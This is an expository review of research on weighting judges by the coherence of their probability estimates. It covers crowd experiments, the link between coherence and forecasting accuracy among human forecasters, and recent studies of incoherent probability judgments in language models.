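About half the workers received information of this kind and had to work out how common each form was on the island, and how likely a turtle with a given form was to be Bayosian. Of 100 turtles, 45 are Bayosians with the E form and 10 are Freqosians with it. The E form therefore occurs in 55% of turtles, and a turtle with it has a 45/55, or 82%, chance of being Bayosian. The other workers received the answers to these questions and had to work backwards to the figures in the table.

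Everyone answered 11 questions, including some whose answers were already on the screen. For each question they moved a slider that set the opposite probability automatically.

### Making conditional probabilities coherent

The rules in earlier studies only added and subtracted probabilities. Collins and colleagues believed that they were the first to apply the coherent approximation principle to conditional probabilities, whose rules also multiply and divide. For the E form, one of the rules is

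P(E) = P(B) × P(E given B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(E given F),

where B stands for Bayosian and F for Freqosian.

Suppose a worker correctly repeats the 50%, 90% and 20% from the table but puts the E form's overall frequency at 70% instead of 55%. The table shows the nearest coherent set.

| | Stated | Nearest coherent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayosian | 50% | 55.3% | 50% |
| E given Bayosian | 90% | 94.1% | 90% |
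| E given Freqosian | 20% | 23.3% | 20% |
| E | 70% | 62.5% | 55% |

The incoherence score, ι, is .106. The correction halves the total squared error, but it changes three correct answers and raises the total absolute error from 15 points to about 20. An organizer who knows that the worker was only copying the first three figures should keep them fixed and change the fourth.

Multiplication also removes the mathematical guarantees. When the rules only add and subtract, the point halfway between two coherent sets of answers is also coherent, and the accuracy theorem depends on this. Suppose one worker answers that all turtles are Bayosian and that all Bayosians and no Freqosians have the E form, so 100% of turtles have it. Another answers 0% to all four questions. Both are coherent. Halfway between them, 50% of turtles are Bayosian, and 50% of Bayosians and no Freqosians have the E form. These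 answers imply that 25% of all turtles have the E form, but the halfway answer to that question is 50%. When the rules involve multiplication, there may be more than one nearest coherent set, moving to one may not reduce the squared error, and the average of several coherent judges' answers may be incoherent.

Collins and colleagues simplified the calculation by correcting each worker's answers in two separate groups. For workers who received the figures in the table, both groups contained those figures. The first group also contained the overall frequencies of the gene forms, and the second also contained the chances that a turtle with a given form was Bayosian. A worker's answer about the share of Bayosians could therefore have two different corrected values.

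### A thousand panels for every setting

Collins and colleagues drew people at random from the data to form simulated panels of 1 to 100 members, in which the same person could appear more than once. They corrected every judge's answers before weighting them and measured accuracy by mean absolute error (MAE). For each panel size, they ran 1,000 simulations and tried three weight formulas: the exponential, the linear-difference and a version of Fan and colleagues' rank weight that equals 1/rank raised to the power β. They set the tuning parameter β to 1, 10 and 100.

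The same β has very different effects in the three formulas. Suppose four judges have incoherence scores of 0, .05, .10 and .20. The table shows the most coherent judge's share of the total weight, which would be 25% under equal weights.

| β | Exponential | Linear-difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 44% | 48% |
| 10 | 47% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The largest reductions in MAE, compared with equal weights, were 21.4% on the general knowledge questions (rank weights, β = 100) and 38.0% on the turtle problems (linear-difference weights, β = 10). Both came from panels of 100.

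The general knowledge figure is easier to interpret, because equal-weight averaging cannot reduce MAE on questions whose correct answer is 0% or 100%. If two students give Armstrong 90% and 50%, their errors are 10 and 50 points, an average of 30, and their average answer of 70% is also wrong by 30 points. Any improvement must come from giving more weight to the better answers. On the turtle problems, where workers could err in either direction, equal-weight averaging already helped, and weighting helped more.

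Adding another judge to a panel of about ten or more usually made little difference. For the students whose related statements were spaced apart, weighted averages beat equal-weight averages in more than 82% of two-person panels, and in every simulated panel once there were 11 members. For the students whose related statements were grouped together, the corresponding figures were 59% and 27 members.

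A higher β lowered the average error on general knowledge but made any given panel slightly less likely to improve. Suppose nine judges give Armstrong 60% and are each a little incoherent, while a tenth is sure that Aldrin was first and answers 0%, 100% and 100%. The equal-weight average for Armstrong is 54%. With β = 100, the tenth judge gets nearly all the weight and the panel's answer falls almost to 0%. Collins and colleagues found that strong weighting often produced answers that were both coherent and certain. These answers were usually right, but when they were wrong, the errors were very large.

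Despite the two best cases, Collins and colleagues recommended the exponential formula, because it allows milder weighting and its results changed more predictably with β and panel size. In a panel of two, the linear-difference formula gives all the weight to the more coherent judge, which worked well. But with β = 1 on the general knowledge questions, its error rose again once the panel had more than four members.

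### The causal route

The first reason for weighting is what Collins and colleagues call the causal route. In some tasks, judges get the right answer by following the rules of probability. The turtle problems supply every number needed, so anyone who copies those numbers correctly and answers coherently must be right. Given 50%, 90% and 20%, the only coherent answer for the E form's frequency is 55%, and the only coherent chance that a turtle with that form is Bayosian is 82%. An incoherent worker has either misread the figures or failed to combine them properly.

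It is unclear why weighting the intelligence analysts by coherence did not help, since they also had all the numbers they needed to work out which tribe a detainee came from. Mandel and colleagues attributed this to the analysts' shared information, but workers within each half of the turtle experiment had the same underlying facts, and weighting helped there.

The difference probably arose because the two checks tested different things. The analysts' score depended only on whether four probabilities totalled 100%, and an analyst could meet that condition by giving each tribe 25% and ignoring the evidence. The turtle workers' score depended on whether their conclusions followed from the figures they had reported. An organizer who wants to use the causal route should therefore ask for the premises as well as the conclusion, and check whether the conclusion follows from them. For the analysts,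 that would have meant asking how common they thought each tribe and attribute was.

### The diagnostic route

The second reason applies to questions that depend on outside knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon gives coherent answers because they are correct. Coherence is then a sign of knowledge, so Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route.

Coherence is a reliable sign of knowledge only if people without the knowledge tend to be incoherent. In one of the two 2013 experiments, dozens of other questions separated the statements about the moon. People who were guessing would have trouble remembering their earlier number, but people who knew the answer wouldn't need to remember it to be coherent.

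Suppose Erin knows who was first to walk on the moon and Theo does not. Theo guesses 50% for Armstrong and 30% for Aldrin. If the questions are together, he sees that his answer for "Armstrong or Aldrin" should be 80%. If they are far apart, he has forgotten his earlier answers and says 50%.

| | Erin | Theo, questions together | Theo, questions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 100% | 50% | 50% |
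| Aldrin | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Either | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| ι | 0 | 0 | .173 |
| Weight with β = 10 | 1 | 1 | .18 |

Spacing the questions apart improves the panel's answers even though it makes Theo's worse. When the questions are together, Erin and Theo have equal weight and the panel gives Armstrong 75%. When they are apart, coherentizing lowers Theo's answer for Armstrong to 40%, but he has so little weight that the panel gives Armstrong 91%.

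Weighting worked better for the students who saw related statements far apart, which supports this reasoning. But spacing does not reveal every student who is wrong. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will give 0%, 100% and 100% in either layout, and no coherence score can distinguish this student from Erin.

### Preventing incoherence or using it

The two routes lead to opposite advice about how to ask questions. For tasks like the turtle problems, Collins and colleagues recommend making the rules as easy to follow as possible, for example by putting related questions side by side or presenting the statistics clearly. They expect this to help only people who understand the rules, so the incoherence score still separates them from those who don't.

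On questions of outside knowledge, the same help can make incoherence scores useless for weighting. If an online form rejected Theo's answers until the first two added up to the third, his incoherence score would always be 0 and the organizer would have no reason to trust Erin more. Such a form makes sense only if the organizer does not plan to use the scores or has just one judge. If Theo is the only judge, he does better when he sees the questions together.

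Many practical questions involve both routes. A forecaster predicting whether a government will fall needs to know the country and also to combine several probabilities correctly. Even the moon question involves some reasoning, because a student who is sure about Armstrong can work out that Aldrin was not first. Collins and colleagues suggest combining coherence weighting with other methods, such as letting judges skip questions, and cite a 2018 experiment in which panels became more accurate when people could choose which questions to answer. In a task like the turtle problems, people who do not know how to combine the figures might choose not to answer.

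### Coherence on other questions

So far, the weights have come from the same-question score, which measures a judge's incoherence on the topic the panel is assessing. If the other-question score worked as well, an organizer could save a lot of effort by using a single test to decide how much to trust each judge on everything else. For each topic, Collins and colleagues based a student's weight on the student's average incoherence across the other 59 topics.

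The results were much weaker. Among students who saw related statements together, weighting by coherence scores from other questions hardly improved accuracy. Among those who saw them far apart, it improved accuracy somewhat, but unevenly. The error fell as panels grew to five members, changed inconsistently between five and 20, and then fell again. The weighted average still beat the equal-weight average in most simulated panels, but only by small amounts, and Collins and colleagues concluded that an organizer would gain or lose little by using the method.

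This helps to answer a question the 2013 study left open. If students had been coherent mainly because they were careful or good with numbers, their scores on other topics should have worked nearly as well. Same-question scores gave a much larger gain, which suggests that coherence mostly reflected knowledge of the topic.

An average over many topics also hides differences within one person. Suppose one student has an ι of .10 on all 60 topics, while another has 0 on 30 topics and .20 on the other 30. Both average .10 and get practically the same other-question weights. The second student may be an expert on half the topics, and only same-question scores can show which half. Collins and colleagues thought a score from closely related topics might work better but did not test this.

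On the turtle problems, Collins and colleagues weighted each worker's answers to one group of questions by the incoherence of that worker's answers to the other group. These other-question scores improved accuracy in most cases, though less than same-question scores did. They attributed the improvement to the causal route, since a person who can apply Bayes' rule to one question can probably apply it to another.

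However, the two groups of questions were similar. Both concerned the same turtles and genes and included the same starting figures, so a worker who misread the share of Bayosians could be incoherent in both groups because of that one mistake. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a test of Bayesian reasoning on one subject would identify good judges of another.

### Four people who always answered 50%

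Incidentally coherent answers to the turtle problems could be inaccurate. Four of the 2,858 workers answered 50% to every question, and their MAE was about .25. Their answers satisfy all the rules because if half the turtles are Bayosian and half of each species have the E form, then half of all turtles have it, and half of those are Bayosian.

With β = 100, panels of 100 sometimes did worse than panels of 25 among workers who had received the figures for each species, although a larger panel should do at least as well. Collins and colleagues found that the larger panels had an error below .05 slightly more often, but that their errors between .20 and .25 increased by more. A larger panel is more likely to include one of the people who always answered 50%. If a pool of 350 workers contains one such person, a random panel of 25 will include that person 7% of the time and a panel of 100 will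 do so 25% of the time. If nobody else on the panel is coherent, strong weighting makes 50% the panel's answer to everything. If one other member is coherent and exactly right, the two share the weight and the error is still about .12.

The damage was limited, since even with the strongest weights, large panels had a lower average error than with equal weighting. Moderate weights reduce the risk because incoherent but roughly accurate members keep some influence. On these problems, Collins and colleagues got the best results from the exponential formula with β = 10 in large panels, or β = 100 in panels of about 10 to 25.

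Removing people who give the same answer to every question is an obvious precaution, but Collins and colleagues thought it probably would not be enough. The turtle check also misses people who repeat a number other than 50%. Setting every slider to 70%, for example, is perfectly coherent, because repeating any one number satisfies the rules whenever a gene has the same frequency in both species.

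One more question would have exposed the habit of answering 50%. A worker who says that 50% of turtles are Bayosians and that 50% of Bayosians have the E form must put the chance that a turtle is a Bayosian with the E form at 25%, so answering 50% again would be incoherent. Checking additivity exposed students with this habit in the same way. The organizer has to include at least one question on which a lazy answer leads to a contradiction.

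### Best cases chosen after the fact

The 21.4% and 38.0% are the most favourable results from a large search. Even counting only same-question scores, each data set had two groups of participants, three formulas, three values of β and 100 panel sizes, which makes 1,800 combinations. Collins and colleagues did not choose a setting using some of the people or topics and then test it on the rest.

Part of the best result is probably luck, as with the 30% from the 2013 study. Suppose nine settings would each reduce the error by 15% in the long run, and chance typically moves each measured result by 3 points. If those movements are independent, the best of the nine will show a reduction of about 19.5% on average. Results from settings tested on the same people are not independent, so the exaggeration is smaller. But the two best cases used different formulas and different values of β, so an organizer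 with a new task could not have known which setting to choose.

The 1,000 simulations also make the general knowledge results look more certain than they are. A simulated panel of 100 was drawn from only 28 or 30 students, so each student appeared in it more than three times on average. The simulations accurately show what would happen with other panels of these same students, but cannot show what would happen with other students.

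Using MAE may also have favoured strong weighting, because exaggerated confidence can improve the score. A judge who is certain about ten statements and right about eight has an MAE of .20 and a Brier score of .20. A judge who gives 80% to the same judgments has a worse MAE (.32) but a better Brier score (.16). Weights that pull a panel's probabilities towards 0% or 100% could therefore improve its MAE and worsen its Brier score.

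The two routes could plausibly explain the differences between the data sets, but the evidence for them is indirect. The students and the online workers differed in who they were, what they answered and how they answered it, and any of these could have affected the value of other-question scores. A direct test would give the same people both kinds of task and vary the spacing of the questions in each. If Collins and colleagues are right, spacing should make weighting more useful on questions of fact but not on problems that supply all the numbers.

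Neither data set contains forecasts. The students and workers answered questions that already had correct answers, but nobody can be a true expert, in the sense of already knowing the answer, on a future event. A well-informed forecaster may reasonably give an event a 60% probability, and must then remember that number to be coherent when asked about the opposite event weeks later. Spacing the questions could therefore make a well-informed forecaster look as ignorant as Theo.

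## 1987 to 2025: do coherent people forecast better?

Collins and colleagues found that a student's coherence on other topics was of little use for weighting the student's answer on a given topic. More coherent people could still be more accurate on average over many questions. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this by correlating people's coherence with their accuracy. The early studies found no consistent link, but the most recent found a moderate one.

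### The early null results

In 1987, George Wright and Peter Ayton found no consistent relationship between how coherent people's probabilities were and how accurate they were. Wright again found none in 1994, working with Gene Rowe, Fergus Bolger and John Gammack. When Mellers and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017, they listed this work with several later studies that had found only weak connections.

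The early studies had low statistical power, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between coherence and accuracy. If the true correlation is .30, a study of 30 people has only a 36% chance of a statistically significant result. It takes about 85 people to raise that chance to 80%.

Their coherence measure was also a problem because it let opposite errors cancel, while the accuracy measure added errors up. In this invented example, two judges give probabilities for two events and their opposites, and both events happen.

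| | Lena | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| First event, its opposite | 40%, 40% | 65%, 40% |
| Second event, its opposite | 60%, 60% | 65%, 40% |
| Average distance from 100%, if opposite errors cancel | 0 points | 5 points |
| Average distance from 100%, if they do not | 20 points | 5 points |
| Brier score | .26 | .14 |

Lena's totals are 80% and 120%, which average exactly 100%. If errors can cancel, she counts as perfectly coherent and Marek as slightly incoherent, although Marek is more accurate. If the measure ignores the direction of the errors, Marek is also the more coherent. A study that lets errors cancel and has many judges like Lena could therefore hide a real link between coherence and accuracy, or even reverse it.

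Mellers and colleagues offered another explanation, that the early studies rarely compared people of very different skill. Correlations shrink when the people compared are similar. If coherence and accuracy correlate at .50 among people in general, the correlation falls to about .28 in a group whose coherence scores vary half as much.

### Students and baseball

In 2012 Elise Weaver and Thomas Stewart measured intelligence, coherence and accuracy in college students. Some researchers have cited their results as evidence against the view that coherence and accuracy are unrelated, while Mellers and colleagues classed the connection as weak. Both readings are possible, since a weak correlation is not zero. Intelligence had an average correlation of .28 with coherence and .17 with accuracy. If only intelligence linked coherence and accuracy, we would expect them to correlate at about .28 × .17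 = .05, and a study would need more than 3,000 people to detect that reliably.

In the same year Tsai and Kirlik reported a correlation between coherence and accuracy in forecasts of the winner of the 2011 Major League Baseball series. Because the forecasts covered only one sport, the most likely explanation is that some forecasters knew more about baseball. A fan who follows baseball closely may give probabilities that are both accurate and coherent, but an organizer could not infer from this how well the same fan would forecast elections.

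Mellers and colleagues also cited studies, including *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), in which weighting people by coherence had improved a panel's accuracy by more than 30%. They said these studies gave people a set of coherence tasks before the forecasts. But the incoherence scores in the 2013 study came from the same statements the students were rating, so its gain is not evidence that coherence is a lasting trait.

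Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced golfers' putting accuracy correlated strongly with an index of consistency and discrimination, which rises when someone treats like cases alike and different cases differently. The index does not involve the rules of probability, so the correlation is not evidence for probabilistic coherence as a trait.

### Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues avoided the problem of similar participants by comparing groups that differed greatly in skill. Each year the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in the IARPA tournament superforecasters. They stayed accurate in later years, so luck alone could not explain their scores. The study compared them with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular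 forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

The first survey contained three reasoning tasks. In one, a commander has intercepted a message in the Alpha cipher, sent at low frequency, and must decide whether the Red or the Blue team sent it. The commander may look at two of four logs, which record each team's use of the ciphers and each team's use of the frequencies. It is useful to choose the same kind of log for both teams, because knowing that Red often uses Alpha means little without knowing how often Blue does. Two of the six possible pairs are useful, so someone choosing at random would pick a useful pair a third of the time. Superforecasters did so 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

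The other two tasks concerned medical tests. In one, the right answer was to choose the test that best separated two diseases over one that was more likely to come back positive for the favoured disease. In the other, it was to decline a test that could not change the treatment. The patient in that problem has an 80% chance of having globoma, and the doctor will treat the most likely disease. The test is positive for half of globoma patients and for everyone with popitis, one of the two alternatives. Even if popitis accounted for all of the other 20%, a positive result would leave the probability of globoma at .4/(.4 + .2), or 67%, so the doctor would still treat globoma. Superforecasters declined the test 71% of the time, compared with 63% for regular forecasters and 38% for undergraduates.

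The second survey had five problems that required Bayes' rule. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was within one percentage point of the correct one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack in an engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
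| Which jar a cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

All three groups did best on the HIV problem, which gave the counts directly (10 infected and 40 uninfected people tested positive). Superforecasters beat the other groups on every problem, but those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong. Superforecasters did better because more of them knew the rule or thought to apply it.

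Of the tasks, these five problems come closest to testing coherence as the literature on repair defines it, because the stated figures allow only one coherent answer. Choosing the right log or medical test is good reasoning about evidence, but it does not produce a set of probabilities whose coherence could be checked.

Mellers and colleagues also combined all their measures into one score per person, which correlated with being a superforecaster at .46 in the first survey and .60 in the second. They estimated that perfectly reliable measures would have given correlations of .73 and .84. These figures are weaker evidence about coherence than they seem. Two of the five items in the first survey's score, and two of the three in the second's, measured how people interpreted phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". More than half of the non-superforecasters were undergraduates, about 20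 years old and without degrees, whereas every forecaster had a degree. Part of the correlation therefore reflects age and education. The corrections for unreliability are also large because the combined scores had reliabilities of only about .40 and .51.

A comparison of groups also cannot show whether coherence or forecasting skill came first. Superforecasters worked in elite teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes together, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. Some superforecasters may have learned to reason coherently by taking part in the tournament.

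### The Coherence Forecasting Scale

Each of these studies used its own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Emily Ho developed a standard questionnaire in her doctoral work at Fordham University. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) reported the validation of this questionnaire, called the Coherence Forecasting Scale, in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*.

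A poster by Ho and Budescu lists five types of item. The table gives an invented example of a rule that each could involve.

| Item type | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes | A 60% chance of rain leaves 40% for no rain |
| Three outcomes | The chances of a win, a draw and a loss total 100% |
| Time horizon | A strike by December is at least as likely as a strike by June |
| Spatial distance | A storm is at least as likely to pass within 100 km as within 50 km |
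| Intervals | A price is at least as likely to fall between 40 and 60 as between 45 and 55 |

The last three examples are all cases of monotonicity, the rule that widening a range can never make it less probable. The scale is a pure other-question score. It measures how well someone understands and applies the rules, whereas ι measures the incoherence of a judge's own forecasts.

A questionnaire loses its value once people have seen the answers, so Ho used automatic item generation to produce several versions that should be equally difficult. To check that two five-part versions were interchangeable, she swapped parts between them, which gives 32 possible combinations, and found that people's scores changed little. When people took the scale again a week later, their two scores correlated at .66 to .76, depending on the version. The scale therefore measures something fairly stable, though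 a single score is quite noisy.

Ho and Budescu tested the scale on 243 people from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Its scores correlated at −.41 with the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.30 to −.51, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. If the scale were perfectly reliable, the correlation would be nearer −.49. The published paper reports that people with higher scores were more accurate in all three tournaments with incentives, one of them on a public platform.

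A correlation of .41 means that the scale accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy between people. If we picked two forecasters at random and guessed that the one with the higher coherence score was more accurate, we would be right about 63% of the time. The scale may also be so easy that it doesn't separate the best forecasters from the good ones. The average score on Good Judgment Open was .88 and the standard deviation was .12, so if the maximum is 1, a forecaster one standard deviation above the average has a perfect score.

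Ho's *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* used the scores to weight forecasters in panels drawn from Good Judgment Open and from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Keeping only the most coherent forecasters was the best of the methods that used test scores. A purely statistical way of combining the forecasts, which needed no test, was more accurate still, but its advantage was less dependable because the results of such methods varied more with panel size than those of the coherence-based methods. An organizer who only wants a good combined forecast may gain as much from choosing a better kind of average as from testing the judges.

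### Is it just intelligence?

The tournaments are evidence that the scale predicts forecasting accuracy better than an ordinary intelligence test would. If the scale worked only because intelligent people are better both at following the rules of probability and at forecasting, an intelligence test should do as well. On Good Judgment Open, the scale predicted accuracy better than numeracy or cognitive reflection, a measure of whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. In all three published tournaments, it explained more of the variation in accuracy than any other psychological or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected.

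*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports how the scale correlated with other tests among 170 people who completed a battery with 20 scores. The correlation was .47 with Raven's matrices (a standard test of abstract reasoning), .41 with cognitive reflection and only .12 with the Berlin test of numeracy. The scale therefore overlaps with intelligence but also measures something different.

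To see how much a second test can add, suppose that cognitive reflection correlates at .30 with accuracy, the scale at .41, and the two tests at .41 with each other. Cognitive reflection alone then explains 9% of the variation in accuracy, the scale alone 17%, and both together 19%. Using both tests therefore explains 10 percentage points more than cognitive reflection alone, but only 2 more than the scale alone.

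The full battery predicted forecasting errors much better than the scale alone had. The average of all 20 scores correlated at −.70 with forecasting errors in the first study, and the estimated ability behind the scores correlated at about −.67 in a second study of 1,194 people. The forecasters in the first study were recruited through Facebook and predicted future values of quantities that change over time, not the chances of single events, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from Good Judgment Open. A sample of the general public also probably includes more very poor forecasters than a website for enthusiasts does, and the tests were better at telling weak performers apart than strong ones.

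The full battery took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues looked for the tests that gave the most information per minute and chose six scores, which did not include the coherence scale. The chosen tests took about 17 minutes and still correlated at −.61 with forecasting error. One of the most informative was denominator neglect, which measures whether people avoid mistakes such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10.

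This is consistent with the finding that the scale was the best single predictor in Ho and colleagues' tournaments. Merkle and colleagues ranked the tests by how much each revealed about one general ability, estimated from all 20 scores, and not by how well each predicted forecasting performance. If the scale captures a skill that matters for forecasting but has little to do with the other tests, this method would undervalue the scale. They acknowledged that a low-ranking test might still reveal something about some aspect of forecasting.

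### Tests and track records

Such tests are mainly a substitute for past accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) followed forecasters through two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, each lasting six to eight months. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy and was useful while few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor once more had.

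Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters and divided them into five groups, roughly in order of strength:

1. Past accuracy.
2. Agreement with other forecasters.
3. Behaviour while forecasting, such as how often people update.
4. Psychological tests.
5. Expertise, such as qualifications or knowledge of the subject.

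They placed incoherence in a judge's own forecasts in the third group, whereas a questionnaire such as Ho's belongs with the psychological tests. They could not measure incoherence in the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, because its website made each set of answers total 100%. The largest body of evidence on skilled forecasters therefore cannot show whether, without that help, superforecasters would have been more coherent than others.

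*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions, so the 75% doesn't measure how well reasoning tasks alone predict accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and skill in Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which supports the view that skill in reasoning with probabilities is partly separate from general intelligence.

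The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. However, one in three superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile, so an organizer who admitted only the top quarter would turn them away.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued in *How bad is incoherence?* (2016) that breaking the rules of probability rarely harms people. A bookmaker who takes money from an incoherent judge is useful in a proof, but few people meet such a bookmaker. They also doubted that psychologists' tasks reveal bad judgment, because the participants may be bored and the problems may be unlike any they face in life.

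Mellers and colleagues report the usual reply, that doctors and judges make the same mistakes in work on which their reputations depend. This answers the complaint that the tasks are artificial, but it doesn't show that the mistakes do much harm, because a mistake can be common among professionals and still do little damage.

The accuracy theorem gives the sceptics some support, because it guarantees only a tiny gain from correcting a small violation. If a judge's probabilities for rain and no rain total 110%, making them coherent reduces the total squared error by only .005.

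The correlations with forecasting accuracy are not evidence that incoherence directly causes large errors either. A forecast of one event is always coherent, and so is any list of forecasts of logically unconnected events. When a tournament asks only such questions, nobody's answers can be incoherent, yet people who do badly on a coherence questionnaire can still forecast worse. Their extra error must come from something that goes with poor scores, such as weaker reasoning, less care or less knowledge. Neither coherentizing their forecasts nor using a website that rejects answers with the wrong total would remove it. Teaching people the rules of probability might help if weak reasoning is the cause, but finding out would take an experiment that trains a random half of the forecasters and compares the accuracy of the two halves.

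## 2024 to 2026: coherence and accuracy in language models

Researchers can easily repeat on AI models the tests they had run on people, because they can ask linked questions in separate sessions, where the model cannot see its earlier answers. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked combinations of probabilities that should cancel out and found patterns of incoherence like those in people. Paleka and colleagues then scored AI forecasters by how much a bettor could gain from their contradictions, and found that the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

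Studies from 2026 make it possible to separate three questions that have different answers: whether the more coherent of two models is also the more accurate, whether a model's contradictory answers are less accurate than its other answers, and whether repairing a contradiction brings an answer closer to the truth.

### A bettor's sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each time, the model saw the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. They asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of two or three ranges, 14 events in all, each in a separate session.

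They scored the answers with a Dutch book, treating the 14 probabilities as prices of tickets that pay $1. The bettor may buy or sell one unit of tickets in total, and the score is the largest profit he can guarantee. In one especially incoherent case, three of the answers allowed the following bets.

| The return will fall between | Stated probability | Bettor's trade |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | .4000 | buys a third of a unit |
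| 0 and 1 | .3833 | buys a third of a unit |
| −1 and 1 | .8167 | sells a third of a unit |

The bettor pays 26.1 cents for the first two tickets and receives 27.2 cents for the third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of his tickets pays a third of a dollar, which he hands to the buyer of the third ticket. Otherwise no ticket pays. He keeps 1.1 cents either way, so the score is .011.

Like ι, the score measures how far the answers are from coherence. It is the smallest change that would make them coherent, where the size of a change is the largest movement in any single answer. Here, raising the first two answers by .011 and lowering the third by .011 is enough. The same answers have an ι of .019, because ι combines the three movements.

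### Whether coherent models are more accurate

The average profit ranged from .002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to .199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from .197 to .216. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of .91. Coherence separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did, since 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed reliably in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

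The models' Brier scores could hardly vary more than this, because daily stock returns are nearly unpredictable. If returns followed a normal distribution, the four ranges would have chances of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. A forecaster who gave these chances every day would average about .205 on the 14 events, close to the middle of the models' scores. Accuracy in this task therefore depends mostly on giving sensible frequencies and avoiding unnecessary errors, including incoherence. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by .199 on average, so coherentizing them would be certain to lower its Brier score by about .003 or more. That is around a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models, so part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy is built into the scoring.

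Leaked outcomes could also have raised it. Andrews and Sarkar took their dates from August to December 2025, after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, but several of the other models had training data from after that period. A model that remembered an outcome would be perfectly coherent and accurate about it, whatever its ability to forecast. Widespread memory seems unlikely, because the prompts hid the company's name and a model that knew the outcomes would have had a Brier score near 0. But the prompts showed the real dates, so a model that remembered a bad day for the whole market would have had some advantage.

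The correct probability of a stock return is unknown, so Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested four systems on 1,000 small invented populations in which they could calculate every probability exactly. The systems included Jev, a commercial service that answers typed questions with probabilities instead of text, and Kev, an open-weight model that does a similar job. When asked to divide 100% among all the categories at once, Kev was slightly more accurate than Jev. But when asked separately about an event and its opposite, Kev gave two probabilities whose sum differed from 100% by 51 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for Jev.

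Another check reversed the ranking of the two systems. Chen and Li asked about the same event once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two options. Kev's two answers differed by 6 points on average and Jev's by 19, but Jev's were closer to the correct values, with an average error of 19 points against Kev's 29. An organizer who chose between the systems by a single coherence check could therefore pick the less accurate one, depending on the check. The study covered only four systems, three of them small, and it does not contradict a general tendency across a wide range of models.

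In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) compared seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems that also had exact answers. The more coherent models again tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about .85 between average incoherence and average error. However, seven models is a small sample, and there were clear exceptions. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent, yet Gemini's average error was almost twice as large.

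### How the question changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar found that a model's coherence can vary greatly with the prompt, though they ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the bettor's profit |
|---|---|
| Adds how often past returns fell in each range | lower |
| Tells the model to count past returns in each range and start from those shares | much higher |
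| Names the company | slightly higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | much higher |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Asks about all 14 events together | almost zero |
| Adds an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had coffee that morning | higher in most versions |

The irrelevant remarks that raised the profit most came from a user who said they felt optimistic and from one who said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Some remarks raised the profit about tenfold. A small shift towards a number is enough to do this. If the gut feeling moves every answer a twentieth of the way towards 70%, the probabilities of the four ranges total 109% instead of 100%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a unit of each then makes a sure profit of .0225, about 11 times the model's usual figure.

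Asking each question five times and averaging the answers removed little incoherence, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Questions with more logical connections raised the profit. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks on the same day, adding the joint events raised the profit by .0024, which was more than the profit in the basic version.

The near-zero profit when the model is given all 14 questions resembles the result for students who saw related statements side by side. This result does not show whether the model's forecasts became more accurate or only more consistent with one another.

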